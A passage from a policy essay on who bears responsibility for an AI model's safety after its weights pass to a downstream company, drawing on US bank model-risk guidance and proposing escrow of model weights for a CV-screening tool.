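The model's results support the civil society groups that opposed shifting duties downstream. They also show a danger in Engler's hope for one fully responsible company. If only the CV-screening company is responsible for its tool and the legal standard is lenient, the original developer has less reason to deliver a good model. A strict standard would avoid this, as would duties for both companies. EU law keeps duties on both after a transfer, but for most general-purpose models the original developer's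 duties are mainly about documentation and don't set a minimum level of safety.

Laufer and colleagues don't model the transfer of weights. A simple way to add it is to assume that having the weights halves the downstream developer's cost of improving safety. Without rules, the final safety level then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Requiring a minimum safety level between 0.625 and 0.75 from the downstream developer alone still lowers safety, but never below the 0.5 that the companies reached without a transfer. A transfer could therefore make up for a poorly designed rule if it does reduce the cost of safety work that much.

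The model simplifies real products by treating safety as a single number that buyers can see and will pay for. Employers, for example, may not pay more for a hiring tool that treats rejected applicants fairly. In that case, neither company has much commercial reason to work on fairness, whether or not the weights are transferred.

### How banks use models they can't open

Banks have for years used purchased models for tasks such as deciding who gets a loan, often without seeing how the vendor built them. The OCC (2011), which supervises national banks in the US, issued guidance on this jointly with the Federal Reserve (whose version is SR 11-7). The guidance expected banks to make up for the missing access in other ways, and didn't require vendors to hand over their code.

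The vendor was expected to explain the model's design, provide test results and state the model's limitations. The bank then had to validate its own use of the model. It could change the inputs slightly and check whether the output changed by a reasonable amount, compare the model with another one, and track how accurate its predictions were for the bank's own customers. The bank was also expected to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and have a plan in case the vendor went out of business or stopped supporting the model.

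The CV-screening company could do much of this through an API. Its tests with different names and career breaks are the same kind of check as changing a borrower's income slightly. It could also run the same CVs through a second supplier's model and review the cases where the models disagree. Agreement would prove less, because both models may have learned the same prejudice from similar texts. The OCC likewise warned banks that a good match with another model could give them false comfort.

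Outcomes are harder to track for a hiring tool than for a lending tool. Neither an employer nor a bank learns how the people it rejected would have done, but a bank can measure exactly whether its borrowers repaid. A manager's opinion of a new employee may repeat the bias that the company is looking for.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. It still accepts that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods, and still expects banks to understand a purchased model, monitor it and compare its results with actual outcomes. But the section on vendors no longer mentions a plan in case the model becomes unavailable. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it.

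The new guidance also excludes generative AI, including the language models in this debate, and AI agents, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice about the change, adds that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems. A credit formula with 30 inputs is also much easier to test from outside than a model that accepts any text. Bank supervision is therefore a good precedent for using closed statistical models, but a weaker one for relying on a closed language model.

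The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a separate framework, mainly for generative AI and agents. Under it, a bank's controls may become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. By the same logic, a hiring tool that rejects applicants automatically would need more testing than one that summarises CVs for a recruiter, even if both used the same model.

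The Federal Reserve also asks banks to consider the combined risk of all their models, including common data or methods that could make several fail at once. A regulator of hiring tools would have even more reason to do this. If 300 companies build on one model, an applicant it underrates may receive the same unfair score from all of them, even if each company has its own copy of the weights.

### Weights in escrow

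Software escrow could provide the missing exit plan. A supplier deposits its source code with an independent agent, who releases it to the customer only if an event specified in the contract occurs, usually the supplier going bankrupt or ceasing to maintain the product. The customer can then keep its business running, and the supplier doesn't have to share the code before that happens.

A supplier could deposit a model's weights in the same way. The CV-screening company would use the API as before and receive the files only if the supplier failed or withdrew the model early. The agent would need to test the deposit by loading the model and comparing its answers with those from the API. For a model as large as Kimi K3, the agent would have to rent a server, but only for a few hours after each new deposit.

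Escrow reduces the number of copies that can leak. If an agent holds one deposit and has a 0.1% chance of a leak each year, the chance over three years is 0.3%, compared with 45% for 20 ordinary copies that each have a 1% yearly chance. But if the supplier goes bankrupt, the agent may release the weights to all 20 customers at the same time, and no supplier remains to send them safety updates or enforce the contract. For a dangerous model, the agent could instead pass the weights to another hosting company, which would keep the service running without giving anyone else a copy.

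The contract also has to define "withdrawal" carefully. If any interruption counted, a government order like the one against Fable 5 could trigger the release of a model that the government had just declared too dangerous to use. A supplier would probably insist on an exception for such orders, which would leave the customer unprotected in one of the cases it worries about most.

An ordinary escrow agreement protects the continuity of the product but doesn't let the customer examine the model before something goes wrong. The escrow agent could also let an auditor test the deposited weights under supervision. Customers might trust this arrangement more than tests on the supplier's servers, because the agent has no product to protect. The agent would need much more computing power and expertise than one that only stores files, and customers would have to pay for both.
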